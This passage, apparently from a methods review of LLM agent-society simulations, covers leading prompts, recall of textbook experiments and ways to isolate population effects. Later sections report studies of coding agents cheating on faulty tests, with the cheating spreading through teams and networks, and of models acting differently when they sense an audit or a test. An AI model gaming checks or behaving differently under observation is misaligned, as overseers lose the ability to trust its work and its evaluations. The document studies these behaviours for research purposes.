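| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't steer agents towards the result | Six models read the prompt and the study's goal; three objections meant a fail | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents can't tell which experiment they are in | Six models tried to name the experiment from its prompt; three correct answers meant a fail | 37.7% |
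| Realism | Claims about people rest on evidence about people | The researchers compared their results with human data | 36.1% |

These percentages cover only the studies with usable data on each principle. Many papers published only part of their prompts, and some linked to empty code repositories. The auditors suspect that such studies would often have failed, so they treat the pass rates as upper limits. Only 14 of the 576 studies (2.4%) met all six principles.

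On average, the six models recognised the experiment in 65.2% of cases and flagged 50.6% of prompts as steering. The results were very different for the ten studies of open-ended agent societies, the category that includes Smallville, where 87.5% passed on unawareness but only 37.5% on minimal control. These percentages imply that only eight of the ten had usable prompts, and that seven of those passed on unawareness and three on minimal control. An open-ended society is hard to match to a textbook experiment, but its designers may still have written the behaviour they hoped to see into the prompts.

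Studies of shared resources, such as fishing games, had the opposite problem. While 57.9% passed on minimal control, only 10.5% passed on unawareness. A neutral prompt doesn't help much if every model already knows how overfishing scenarios end, although researchers dispute how much this recall explains agents' behaviour.

### Five experiments, run again

These failures matter only if they change results, so the auditors reran five published experiments. They chose experiments that had complete code, failed on minimal control or unawareness, and were presented as resembling human behaviour. The five are not a random sample, so they can't show what share of all published results would disappear. The models named for four of them (versions of GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and GPT-4o mini) are also old.

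Two of the reruns changed only an instruction. In a simulation by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), two of 30 agents received a false news story at the start, and the group discussed it for 20 rounds. The prompt included a statement that humans often show confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits their existing beliefs, and an instruction to do the same. When the auditors deleted this instruction, the share of agents who believed the story at the end fell from 56% to 33%.

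Belief in the story still rose from two of the 30 agents (7%) to an average of 33%, or about eight more agents, so the auditors overstate the result when they say that its spread "largely collapsed". It is also odd that confirmation bias increased belief, since most agents didn't believe the story at the start and a biased agent should have kept rejecting it. The agents repeated the instruction in their reasoning and then endorsed the story, which suggests that they took it as a cue to act gullible. An instruction can therefore change behaviour in a direction that you wouldn't expect from its literal meaning.

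Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a telephone game in which a message passes along a chain of 15 agents, each instructed to pass it on "as accurately as possible". When the auditors removed those words, messages lost their original meaning faster. The instruction had made the group look more reliable than it was, so steering agents through the prompt can hide a collective failure as well as create one.

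The other three reruns changed what agents knew and how they learned it. Cisneros-Velarde (2024) tested whether three agents settle into "balanced" relationships, for example two friends with a common enemy. In the original study, each agent received a full account of who liked whom. In the rerun, the auditors hid this account, so agents had to work out the relationships from conversation. Balanced triads fell from 61% to 34% of 640 runs.

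Hiding the relationships may not explain the whole drop, because the auditors also gave the agents personalities and let them describe their feelings in their own words. When they added the changes in stages, interaction alone made almost no difference. The balanced share was 14 percentage points lower with personalities and 26 points lower with the measures that concealed the theory. If the stages were cumulative, as the description suggests, personalities account for about half of the drop.

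Some balance also remained, since 34% is still well above the starting level. Only five of the 64 possible starting arrangements, or 8%, are balanced if feelings have to be mutual within each pair. The remaining balance may just reflect friendliness, because three agents who all like each other count as balanced, and the agents in the new version tended to keep every friendship they had.

Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) studied herding by showing an agent a multiple-choice question along with other agents' supposed answers. When the auditors replaced this list with a conversation among live agents, the tested agent changed its answer less often. The odds of changing were about 1.5 times as high with the list, so if 20% of agents changed their answer after a conversation, about 28% would do so after reading the list. However, the majority view is easier to see in a list than in a conversation,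 so the agents may have conformed less in conversation because they were less sure what the others thought.

The original pattern persisted in the fifth experiment. De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023) had added agents to a social network one at a time, and each newcomer chose its friends from a list that showed how many friends everyone already had. A few agents became far more popular than the rest. The auditors hid these numbers and had each newcomer chat with every existing member instead, which takes almost 45,000 conversations for a network of 300. A few agents still became far more popular, and the auditors found no significant difference between the two networks in how concentrated popularity was. The estimate is imprecise, but the result shows that a leading prompt doesn't prove a finding false, so researchers have to rerun the experiment with a different prompt to check it.

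### How reliable is the audit?

To check the verdicts on minimal control, the auditors compared each model with human coders on 33 simulations from 20 papers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The six models averaged 0.49, ranging from 0.24 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.61 for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. If half of all prompts are steering and chance agreement is therefore 50%, a kappa of 0.49 means that model and human agree on about 75% of prompts. The final verdicts combined the six models' votes and may be more accurate than a typical single model's, but the published agreement figures are only for individual models.

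The results also varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 flagged 72% of the prompts as steering and Gemini only 27%, so the average of 50.6% depends a lot on which models the auditors picked. In one known error, models often flagged personality traits, which the human coders considered a legitimate way to make agents differ. The audit is good evidence that steering is common, though its estimate of the exact rate is unreliable.

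The prompt used to test unawareness is itself leading. It asked each model to recognise the design, say whether it replicated a social experiment, and name the phenomenon under study. A model that can do this when asked may not do it while playing a fisher, so 65.2% measures how many experiments models can identify, not how often agents identify them during a run.

### When the AI population is the subject

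The auditors were testing claims about human society. They say the principles don't apply to studies of whether a group of machines shows some behaviour, regardless of what people would do. A safety researcher can still use several of the principles, but not all of them.

A test of deployed agents doesn't need to simulate humans realistically, and it may have to leave out individual profiles too. If a company runs a thousand copies of one purchasing agent, the test should use identical agents. Giving each a different life story could hide the danger that they all make the same mistake at once. The agents' memory should work as it does in the deployed system, even if that means erasing it every night.

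Agents must still interact, because there can be no population effect without interaction. But the rule against showing them group statistics needs changing. A real marketplace might display how many agents have bought a product, so a tally that code computes from live purchases is a legitimate way for agents to influence each other. A tally that the researcher made up can show how an agent reacts to apparent popularity, but not that a group of agents would produce that popularity.

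Unawareness still matters too, for a different reason. An agent that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it would at work.

Minimal control matters most, but it can't mean an empty prompt. Businesses tell their agents to maximise profit, so a test without such an instruction would be unrealistic. *The PIMMUR Principles* counts an instruction as steering if the simulation would still run without it but the reported behaviour would probably disappear. For an AI population, I would add a second condition, that real operators write such instructions. "Maximise profit" meets this condition, but "treat rival merchants as possible partners" probably doesn't.

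### Delete, reverse, paraphrase

A researcher can test each suspicious instruction in three ways: delete it, reverse it, or reword it without changing its meaning.

Removing an instruction from the prompt tests whether the behaviour depends on it. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) simulated a group discussion among 20 agents, 16 of whom privately opposed the policy being discussed. The agents' prompts described the policy as popular and gave them the goal of fitting in. Across eight models, between 64% and 94% of the opponents failed to object in public. When both the goal and the claim of popularity were removed, the range was 52% to 92%. YS concludes that following instructions can't explain the conformity.

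This conclusion is too confident, because the prompt still contained other pressure to conform. Each scenario described who had endorsed the policy, in wording designed to make dissent risky. The scoring also counted neutral statements as conformity, so an agent that only asked a question could be counted as hiding its views. The effect varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Conformity fell by 40 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B, barely changed for Kimi K2.7, and rose by 10 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a deletion test on one model is weak evidence about another.

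Still, YS was right to delete the two passages both separately and together. If two sentences encourage the same behaviour, removing only one may change nothing because the other is enough. With a long prompt, a researcher can start by removing every instruction that the simulation can run without, then put them back one at a time. The researcher should also test the tool descriptions this way, since Emergence World's arson tool came with a suggested motive.

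Reversal shows how easily an instruction can override the behaviour. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), an explicit instruction against collusion drove agents' prices below the competitive level, almost to the cost of production. This doesn't show that an instruction caused the high prices in the first place. Only deleting the suspected instruction can test that. If prices stay high after deletion but fall after reversal, high prices are probably the agents' default in that market, though operators can override it with an instruction.

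Paraphrasing a prompt can change the result substantially, even when the original wording seemed unimportant. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two GPT-5.2 agents with the same strategic persona play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and varied the format in which they presented the persona. Over 30 matched pairs of runs, the agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with one format and 23.0% with another.

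The agents' influence on each other made this worse. The same change of format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points when two agents played each other, but by an average of only 27 against opponents with fixed strategies. Interaction also increased the effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reduced it for DeepSeek-V3.2. Testing a paraphrase on one agent is therefore not enough to show that it is harmless in a group.

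Other evidence on paraphrasing is mixed. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), rewording one shared role instruction changed a simulation's score for reproducing known effects from 0.220 to 0.593. But in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), paraphrases moved scores by only 1.3 to 13.3 points, and changes to the agents' design moved them more in every comparison.

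*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) separates changes of wording from changes to the simulation itself. By that standard, hiding the friend counts in the network experiment changed the design, even though it looks like an edit to the prompt. A design change that alters the result may reveal a real cause, such as what agents know about each other, but a formatting change like a bullet point probably doesn't.

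Any edit to a prompt might change the outcome a little, so paraphrases also provide a baseline for the other two tests. The PIMMUR auditors reworded their fake news prompts for this reason. The gap between the versions with and without the confirmation-bias instruction was still 16 percentage points, down from 23, so the instruction itself very probably mattered.

Suppose the merchants' prompt includes "avoid damaging price wars", and they charge matching high prices in 70% of runs. The researcher rewords the full prompt in five ways that keep its meaning and gets rates between 60% and 80%. If deleting the sentence lowers the rate to 62%, the change is no larger than rewording alone can produce. If deleting it lowers the rate to 15%, the sentence caused most of the price-fixing, and the finding is about merchants given that instruction. If the rate stays near 70% after the researcher removes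 every optional instruction, the prompt's advice probably isn't the cause, but the merchants may still be reproducing market behaviour described in the model's training data.

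## Are the agents repeating experiments they have read about?

Even without leading instructions, the merchants may fix prices because their models were trained on text about cartels. The training data probably also covered the classic experiments in economics and psychology and their results. If a simulated population reproduces a textbook result, the result alone can't show whether it came from recall or from real interaction. Models often recognize published simulations; the six tested in *The PIMMUR Principles* identified the purpose in 65.2% of cases.

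When a study is about AI populations themselves, behavior that the agents recall from their reading isn't always an artifact. If agents acting as merchants in a real market formed a cartel because they remembered how cartels work, customers would still pay too much. But a sandbox may resemble a textbook example far more closely than a real market does, so the agents may fix prices only in the sandbox.

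### The naming-game dispute

The best-known argument about recall concerns the naming game, a classic model of how a group settles on a shared word without a leader. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language-model agents play it in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). At each step, two random agents each pick a name from a list. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees a record of its own past rounds but nothing about the rest of the population. Whole populations came to use a single name.

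Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argued that the agents might be reproducing known results. ("Data leakage" means that the training text contained the answer to a test.) They gave 14 models the rules and asked which theory the game resembled, what the best move was after a match, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful name. The models were worse at predicting that everyone would converge, but many still predicted it. Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the simulation's code narrows an agent's list to the matched name after each success, which makes later matches more likely whatever the model does.

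Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that this narrowing is a standard part of the game and favours no particular name. They mainly argued that recognising a coordination game doesn't tell an agent which name the population will adopt, because all the names earn the same reward. They also asked models whether they were facing one player or a whole population. The models always answered one player, so they had not matched the prompt to the population experiments in the literature.

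The models' own advice would prevent consensus if agents followed it rigidly. Suppose agents A and B match on one name, and C and D match on another. If all four always repeat the name that worked, A and C will never match, so the group will never agree.

This is a good argument that the agents aren't recalling a fixed script. But a model might still have learned from its training text to copy whatever its recent partners chose, and a population that follows this rule can reach consensus.

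### Which results could recall produce?

Recall could therefore explain the consensus, but it explains the other results much less well. Agents that showed no preference between names when tested alone still formed populations that settled on some names more often than others. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, and its direction and strength differed between models. The agents could not have learned from any published experiment which name to favour.

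Small committed minorities, which always used a different name, could also overturn an established convention. An agent that had memorised "the group agrees and stays there" would have ignored them. Populations running on Llama 3.1 70B sometimes dropped an agreed name for another even with no committed agents present, which isn't how the textbook game ends. These results probably required interaction, even if each agent's way of choosing came from something it had read.

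A later experiment found that agents can also agree quickly by choosing the first name in a list, without recalling the game or negotiating much. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the naming game with 24 agents and ten names. With six of the models, a convention formed within 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the software could detect one. In the logs for five of these models, the first 20 interactions were all matches on the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf first concluded that the agents were recalling how the game ends.

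But every agent had received the names in the same order. When each agent got its own shuffled list, those five models took 75 to 129 interactions to agree, so some negotiation took place. They still settled on the same name as before, which suggests that the agents shared a bias towards that name. Such a bias can make a population look coordinated even if its model was never trained on text about naming games.

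Bin Tareaf also estimated how large a committed minority had to be to overturn a convention. In human experiments the figure was between 21% and 25% of the group. Of the seven models with an estimate, two needed a minority of 20% and five needed 30% or more, so none fell in the human range. This is some evidence that the agents weren't recalling the published figure, though an agent that can't see the size of the minority would struggle to reproduce the figure even if it did recall it.

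### Knowing an effect and reproducing it

*Bias Cascade*, from November 2026, tests whether a model that knows about an effect will reproduce it in a simulation. It uses 30 tasks from classic studies of people, each of which changes one social factor, such as whether group members can punish each other. In the knowledge test, a model reads a description and predicts the direction of the effect. In the simulation, agents running on the same model go through both versions of the task without seeing the study's title or expected result. The score for each test is:

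score = share of results in the right direction − share in the wrong direction

GLM-5.3, the best of the eight models, scored 0.847 for knowledge but only 0.453 for simulation. In simulation, 66.0% of its results went in the right direction and 20.7% in the wrong one. The other seven models also scored lower for simulation than for knowledge. In one task, 12 agents voted in turn on a comment that started with a score of −1, 0 or +1. The model could state that a head start attracts upvotes, but all 12 upvoted the comment whatever its starting score.

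The researchers then varied the conditions for GLM-5.3's agents.

| Change | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.453 |
| Neutral background information | 0.433 |
| Historical material on classic studies | 0.413 |
| The model's own prediction of the effect | 0.520 |
| 1.5 times as many agents | 0.427 |
| Twice as many agents | 0.520 |
| Worst rewording of the role instruction | 0.220 |
| Best rewording of the role instruction | 0.593 |

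Only the two rewordings made a statistically significant difference. This counts against the simplest recall explanation, because agents that reproduce classic results from memory should do much better when the prompt contains the expected result. Agents that followed simple written rules scored 0.853, so the tasks were possible. Two tasks were closely related to the naming game. Averaged over all eight models, agents scored 0.450 on whether wider mixing helps a convention spread and 0.150 on whether a larger committed minority wins more converts.

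However, the score can miss recall that affects both versions of a task, because it depends on the difference between them and each agent sees only one. In a task about a shared resource, agents used up the whole stock in more than 80% of runs, whether or not they could see how much each member took. This counts as no effect in the score. But depletion is the most famous outcome for a shared resource, and the agents may have recalled it in both versions. *Bias Cascade* is therefore good evidence that agents don't reliably recall how a change alters a group, but much weaker evidence that they don't recall the usual outcome of a task.

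Among runs where the model had predicted the effect correctly, the simulation was less likely to reproduce it when the outcome depended on many rounds of interaction, so recall is probably a bigger threat to results that follow from a single decision.

### Signs of recall in an asset market

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, looked for recall more directly. They repeated a 2008 experiment in which six people forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods, and replaced the people with agents running on 15 different models. The forecasts themselves set the price:

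price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the asset's average dividend, and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also what the asset is worth. If everyone forecasts 200, the price is about 193, so a shared forecast far above the asset's worth turns out to be nearly correct. Most of the human groups produced bubbles, with prices rising towards a cap of 1,000.

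The researchers searched the agents' stated reasons for words that might indicate recall, such as the names of the original authors. One OpenAI model, o3, used the word "laboratory" 311 times in 1,800 justifications. The researchers found that o3 used the word while working out how to earn more, and didn't try to copy human participants. Its use of the word suggests that o3 identified the market as an experiment, but doesn't show that it was reproducing the experiment's result.

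A word search can also miss cases where a model recalls the experiment. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 used none of the telltale words, but both named the original paper when the researchers showed them the instructions and asked directly. So did o3 and Gemini 3 Flash. These four and Gemini 2.5 Flash could describe the paper's main finding at least some of the time. No model correctly guessed how high the bubbles went, and most guesses were between 100 and 300. This suggests the models knew the outline of the experiment but not its details, although the outline may be enough for an agent to start a bubble.

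Sorting the models by whether they showed signs of recall is more informative.

| | Formed bubbles | Formed no bubbles |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of recall | 1 model (o3) | 4 models |
| No signs of recall | 4 models | 6 models |

If recall caused the bubbles, they should have been more common among the models that recognised the experiment, but they were less common. This is only modest evidence because there were just 15 models. The models that recognised the experiment also tended to be more capable, so they may have avoided bubbles because they could work out the asset's value from the dividend and the interest rate.

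A model's knowledge of an experiment can still affect a market without making the market repeat the textbook ending. Saxena and colleagues put one Gemini 3 Flash agent in a market with five Qwen3-14B agents, which had shown no signs of recall. The Gemini agent sometimes mentioned the price formula in its reasons, although the formula was never in its instructions. It earned an average of 535.5 points per period, compared with 387.9 for the Qwen agents, and the bubbles grew and burst faster than in markets with only Qwen agents. GPT-5 Mini had also recognised the experiment, but it earned only 320.1 points when it took Gemini's place, so recognition alone can't explain Gemini's success.

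### Moving the textbook answer

Word searches and direct questions can't fully settle whether agents are recalling or reasoning when both would produce the same behaviour. A researcher can separate them by changing the payoffs so that the two predict different behaviour. The ultimatum game is a good candidate because Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that recall may contaminate its results. In their informal tests in early 2024, most models attributed their choices to the existing literature.

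In this game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third of the points. Bin Tareaf changed one rule so that the responder gets 40 points for rejecting. The table shows what two kinds of responder would do under the new rule.

| Offer | Responder that follows the payoffs | Responder that recalls human behaviour |
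|---|---|---|
| 20 | Rejects, because 40 is more than 20 | Rejects, because the offer is insulting |
| 37 | Rejects, because 40 is more than 37 | Accepts, because the offer is above a third |
| 45 | Accepts | Accepts |

Only offers between about a third of the total and 40 points distinguish the two. In Bin Tareaf's first version, copies of the same model made the offers, and with seven of nine models no offer fell in that range. A second version therefore gave every responder the same fixed offers, from 10 to 50 points.

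Refusing an offer paid 40 points, and of the 12 open models, only R1-Distill set its cut-off correctly. It rejected offers of up to 37 points over 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points, as we would expect if it were recalling the human cut-off. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, even offers of 10. Neither recall of the human result nor sensible reasoning explains this, so an agent that ignores the payoffs isn't necessarily repeating a result it has read about.

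Bin Tareaf also changed the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma so that cooperating scored higher in every round, whatever the other player did. Qwen3-32B never betrayed its partner in the first nine rounds, but did so in 32% of final rounds. In the ordinary game, betrayal is safest in the last round because the partner can't retaliate. In the changed version, betrayal lowered the model's score even in the last round, so the model was very probably repeating a pattern from the ordinary game.

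The same method casts some doubt on the naming game results. Bin Tareaf reports that convention formation was "not reversed" when the game rewarded agents for choosing different names, and counts this as a sign of robustness. If this means the agents kept choosing the same names, it suggests recall or a shared bias, because agents following the payoffs would have chosen different ones.

Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably prevent recall. R1-Distill was the only model in Bin Tareaf's tests with special training in reasoning, which might suggest that reasoning helps, but *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) found the opposite with GPT-4o, an older model. After the rewards in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma were flipped so that cooperation was no longer the best strategy, GPT-4o's defection rate rose from zero to 70% when it answered directly, but only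 to 35% when it reasoned first. In its reasoning, it identified the game without being told and got some of the new payoffs wrong. These models are all well behind the current best, which may read payoffs more carefully but probably also recognise more experiments.

In the simulated market, the researcher could add a cheap substitute that customers switch to whenever prices rise, so that a high price loses money even if every merchant charges it. Merchants that still match each other's high prices are probably imitating cartels they have read about, or ignoring the payoffs. If they lower their prices instead, the original price-fixing was probably a response to profit.

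### New names and new games

Renaming a scenario is easier than changing its payoffs, but Barrie and Törnberg doubt it works, because a model can recognise a game's structure even when the names change. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested this with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people hear a group give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. Each agent read five scripted wrong answers before giving its own. In one comparison, the prompt named the experiment and gave the agent an agreeable personality. Llama 3.3 70B followed the group 46.2% of the time when the task used lines and 3.8% when it used invented strings of symbols. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 96.7% and 85.8%.

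The drop for Llama suggests that it was mostly recalling the textbook version, although some of the drop may be because the new task is harder. The GPT-OSS result is more ambiguous, because the model may generally tend to conform when prompted in this way, or it may have recognised the experiment behind the symbols. If harm disappears after renaming, recall is a likely cause, but if it remains, the test doesn't show whether recall caused it.

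Barrie and Törnberg would prefer a completely new game. They admit that this is hard for social scientists, who would also need a new theory of human behaviour. Safety researchers have an easier task because they can base the scenario on the agents' real work. A purchasing agent's inbox, for example, doesn't look much like a textbook game. Researchers can still ask several models what the scenario resembles before using it.

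A researcher can also ask each model to identify the experiment, then analyse the models that can do so separately from the rest. Bin Tareaf did this and found that recognition predicted none of the behaviours measured. The asset market gave a similar result, so splitting the data this way seems a weak substitute for changing the payoffs. A model may recognise a game and still reason through its choices, or follow a familiar pattern without being able to name it.

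### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may also recognise that it is in an experiment without knowing which one. Bose tested an extreme version of this by comparing prompts that named the study with prompts that presented the same task as routine work. With the original line task and no personality in the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B followed the group 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the Asch experiment, and never when the task looked routine. In some answers, it stated the correct length but still went with the group. Two Llama models almost never conformed under either prompt. The prompt that named the experiment also included the word "conformity", which may have hinted at what to do, so this isn't clean evidence about the effect of suspecting an experiment.

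In another task, agents divided points between two groups, and GPT-OSS-120B sometimes refused to take part. Naming the study raised refusals from 14.4% to 23.8% when the groups had names from the original experiment, and lowered them from 19.4% to 10.0% when the groups were plainly fictional. Each condition had at most 160 trials, so the evidence is modest, but it suggests that a label can make a model more or less cautious. Bose also cites earlier studies in which reasoning models refused more when they perceived an audit and complied more when a task seemed hypothetical. The models carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognised the prompt as unreal.

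Agents may therefore burn down the library if they think the simulated town is a game, because nothing seems to be at stake, or may behave unusually well if they suspect an audit. None of these studies tested whether suspicion spreads, but one message about being in a simulation could reach the whole town if the agents talk to each other.

A researcher can search the agents' messages and reasoning for remarks about being tested, then run the same scenario with more and fewer signs that it is a test. If theft falls from 30% of runs to 5% when realistic invoices replace round numbers and storybook names, most of the theft was probably a response to the artificial setting. If the rate stays the same, the signs may not matter, or the agents may have suspected a test in both versions.

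## How can interaction be shown to have caused the harm?

Suppose the merchants still charge matching high prices after the researcher has removed the leading instructions and changed the payoffs to rule out recall. Each merchant might have charged the same price with no rivals around, so the researcher still has to estimate the population effect:

population effect = average outcome with live peers − average outcome in the solo baseline

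A fair comparison gives the solo agent the same instructions, information, tools and computing budget as the agents in the group. If merchants overcharge in 70% of weeks when they share a market and in 55% when they trade alone, the population effect is 15 percentage points.

The computing budget matters because agents in a group usually generate more text, which gives them more room to reason. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents did as well as teams or better on multi-step questions when both used the same number of reasoning tokens. Writing more can also change behaviour by itself. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) found that agents' answers to a personality questionnaire shifted by 0.92 points after 30 rounds of conversation and by 0.69 points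 after they wrote privately for just as long.

Equal information is harder to define. A message from a teammate may give an agent a useful trick, and the agent may also treat the message differently because a teammate sent it. No single baseline can separate these effects, so a researcher needs several comparisons.

### From one agent to a network

Each set-up in the table adds one thing to the set-up above it.

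| Set-up | What the agent has | What the added element tests |
|---|---|---|
| Solo agent | Only its own task | Nothing yet |
| Solo agent with the content | The text that a peer would have sent, with no source | Whether the information is enough |
| Replayed peers | The same text, presented as a teammate's message | Whether the source matters |
| Live team | Teammates that respond | Whether agents' reactions to each other matter |
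| Network | Many agents, each of which sees only a few others | Whether the behaviour spreads beyond its source |

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) uses the first three set-ups. An agent answers a question alone, then answers it again after seeing either nothing new, other answers with no source given, or those same answers attributed to named people.

Replacing an agent's peers with recorded messages gives every agent the same input, so the researcher knows exactly what each agent saw, but the recordings can't respond to what the agent does. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, studied small models that played repeated two-player games. Letting the players exchange one sentence before each move cut their rate of switching moves from 63.8% to 18.9%. The researchers then replayed recorded games, replaced single messages with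 other text, and calculated how the probability of the next move changed. This measures an agent's immediate response but not how its partner would have reacted to a different move. To include such reactions, they altered the activations of two models and reran whole games.

In a live team, the researcher also has to control how much each agent sees. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, tested whether four accounts pushing an opinion are more persuasive than one. Every ordinary agent saw exactly one of these posts per round, whether there were four accounts or one. If the four accounts had also posted four times as much, the extra posts might well have made them seem more persuasive. On a scale from −3 to +3, four accounts moved opinions 0.057 further than one account with the smaller models and 0.040 less far with the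 larger ones, and both differences could be due to chance.

In the same study, agents with a feed of popular posts used slightly more similar wording than agents that saw only the topic. The feed showed other agents' posts and ranked them by likes, so this comparison can't separate the effect of reading posts from the effect of ranking. Adding a comparison with a randomly ordered feed would separate the two.

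### Cheating in coding teams

Vaid (2026) followed most of this sequence in 17 experiments, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Vaid preregistered each experiment, writing down its design and main analysis before running it. Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model.

Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which was faulty and passed only code that returned a wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent, against its instructions, wrote code that detected the faulty test and returned the wrong answer.

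When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, and 33% cheated in the first round. Interaction can't explain this increase of 26 percentage points, because the record was still empty then and no agent had seen a teammate do anything.

The team instructions, but not the solo instructions, also included a statement that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a further experiment, solo agents received this statement and team agents did not.

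| | Without the acceptance sentence | With the acceptance sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Solo agent | 4 of 60 (7%) | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| Team agent with an empty record | 4 of 68 (6%) | 133 of 408 (33%) |

The sentence explains the whole gap in cheating between team and solo agents. With the same instructions, team agents cheated no more often than solo agents, and possibly less often, although the four figures come from three experiments. Deleting instructions one at a time would also have shown that the sentence caused the gap.

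After the first round, agents could read their teammates' code. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures apparently come from the live teams, where Vaid didn't choose which agents saw a cheat. Teammates worked on the same problem, and some problems are probably easier to cheat on than others. If so, agents would mostly see cheats on problems where they were already likely to cheat.

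In a later experiment, Vaid prepared the record and decided how many accepted cheats it contained. One cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%, an increase of 52 percentage points, compared with 90 in the live teams. The experiments may have used different problems, which could explain some of the gap. The smaller figure is still very large, and it is the better estimate of the causal effect. With two other OpenAI models, one cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86% (gpt-4.1) and from 17% to 58% (gpt-5.6-terra). Pooling ten comparisons, Vaid estimates that seeing a teammate's accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by 119, or by 63 with a second statistical method. The baseline for these figures mixes agents working alone with agents that had an empty record, so they don't isolate the effect of having teammates.

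### What made agents copy the cheat?

All 84 agents repeated the cheat when the record presented it as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 did when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. Most of the effect therefore came from seeing a working example labeled "accepted", and attributing it to a teammate added 14 percentage points. In a real team, though, the example would be in the record only because another agent had written it.

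An earlier experiment found a much weaker effect. Giving solo agents a working cheat without naming its source raised the number who cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and attributing it to an accepted teammate made no difference. The cheat's wording may explain the weaker effect. In a separate comparison, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat written by another agent, but only 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters. Researchers who replay peer messages should therefore take them from real runs, because using invented ones may lead them to badly underestimate how far a behaviour spreads.

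Vaid also changed the cheat's label while keeping the cheat the same. Agents copied an accepted cheat 96% of the time. This fell to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Most agents copied the cheat even when the record labelled it rejected. Since Vaid assigned the labels, these differences are good evidence that approval encourages copying.

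The experiment in which an AI reviewer chose the labels is harder to interpret. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one (34%) cheated. Vaid concludes that rejecting a cheat offers little protection. But in the earlier teams, 6% or 33% of agents with an empty record cheated, depending on the acceptance sentence. If 33% of these agents would have cheated anyway, the rejected cheats did almost no harm. Removing rejected cheats from the record in half the runs would show how much they affect the rate of cheating.

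When a cheat had no label and the instructions had no acceptance sentence, 54 of 84 agents copied it. The number fell to 18 when an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat. A message from the cheater recommending the cheat had no effect (53 of 84). But once the record labelled the cheat accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. An operator would therefore want warnings to arrive before the automatic check approves anything.

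Cheating also carried over to new problems, mainly through the agent's memory of the conversation. When both problems were in the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first cheated on the second 70% of the time, even though the second problem's record was empty. Without the earlier cheat, the rate was 32%. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% with the earlier cheat and 32% without it, so most of the effect disappeared.

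Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so it understood the problem. It may still not be safe in other teams, because a model's susceptibility also depends on the setting. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, often copied cheats from a teammate's code, while GPT-5.5 almost never did.

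### Contagion in networks of 256 agents

For the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each network, one planted agent always cheated, 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, and the other 191 were free to choose. Every agent could read the unlabelled code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round.

On one problem, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% cheated three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, 12% cheated in that later round. Cheating reached 34% in networks with random links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other, but Vaid had too few networks to tell whether the layout mattered.

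On a second problem, nobody cheated, so the planted cheat clearly failed to spread. The paper's total of 3,055 agents counts each agent once per round, which is consistent with four networks over four rounds. With only two problems, the experiment can't show how often a cheat would spread in general.

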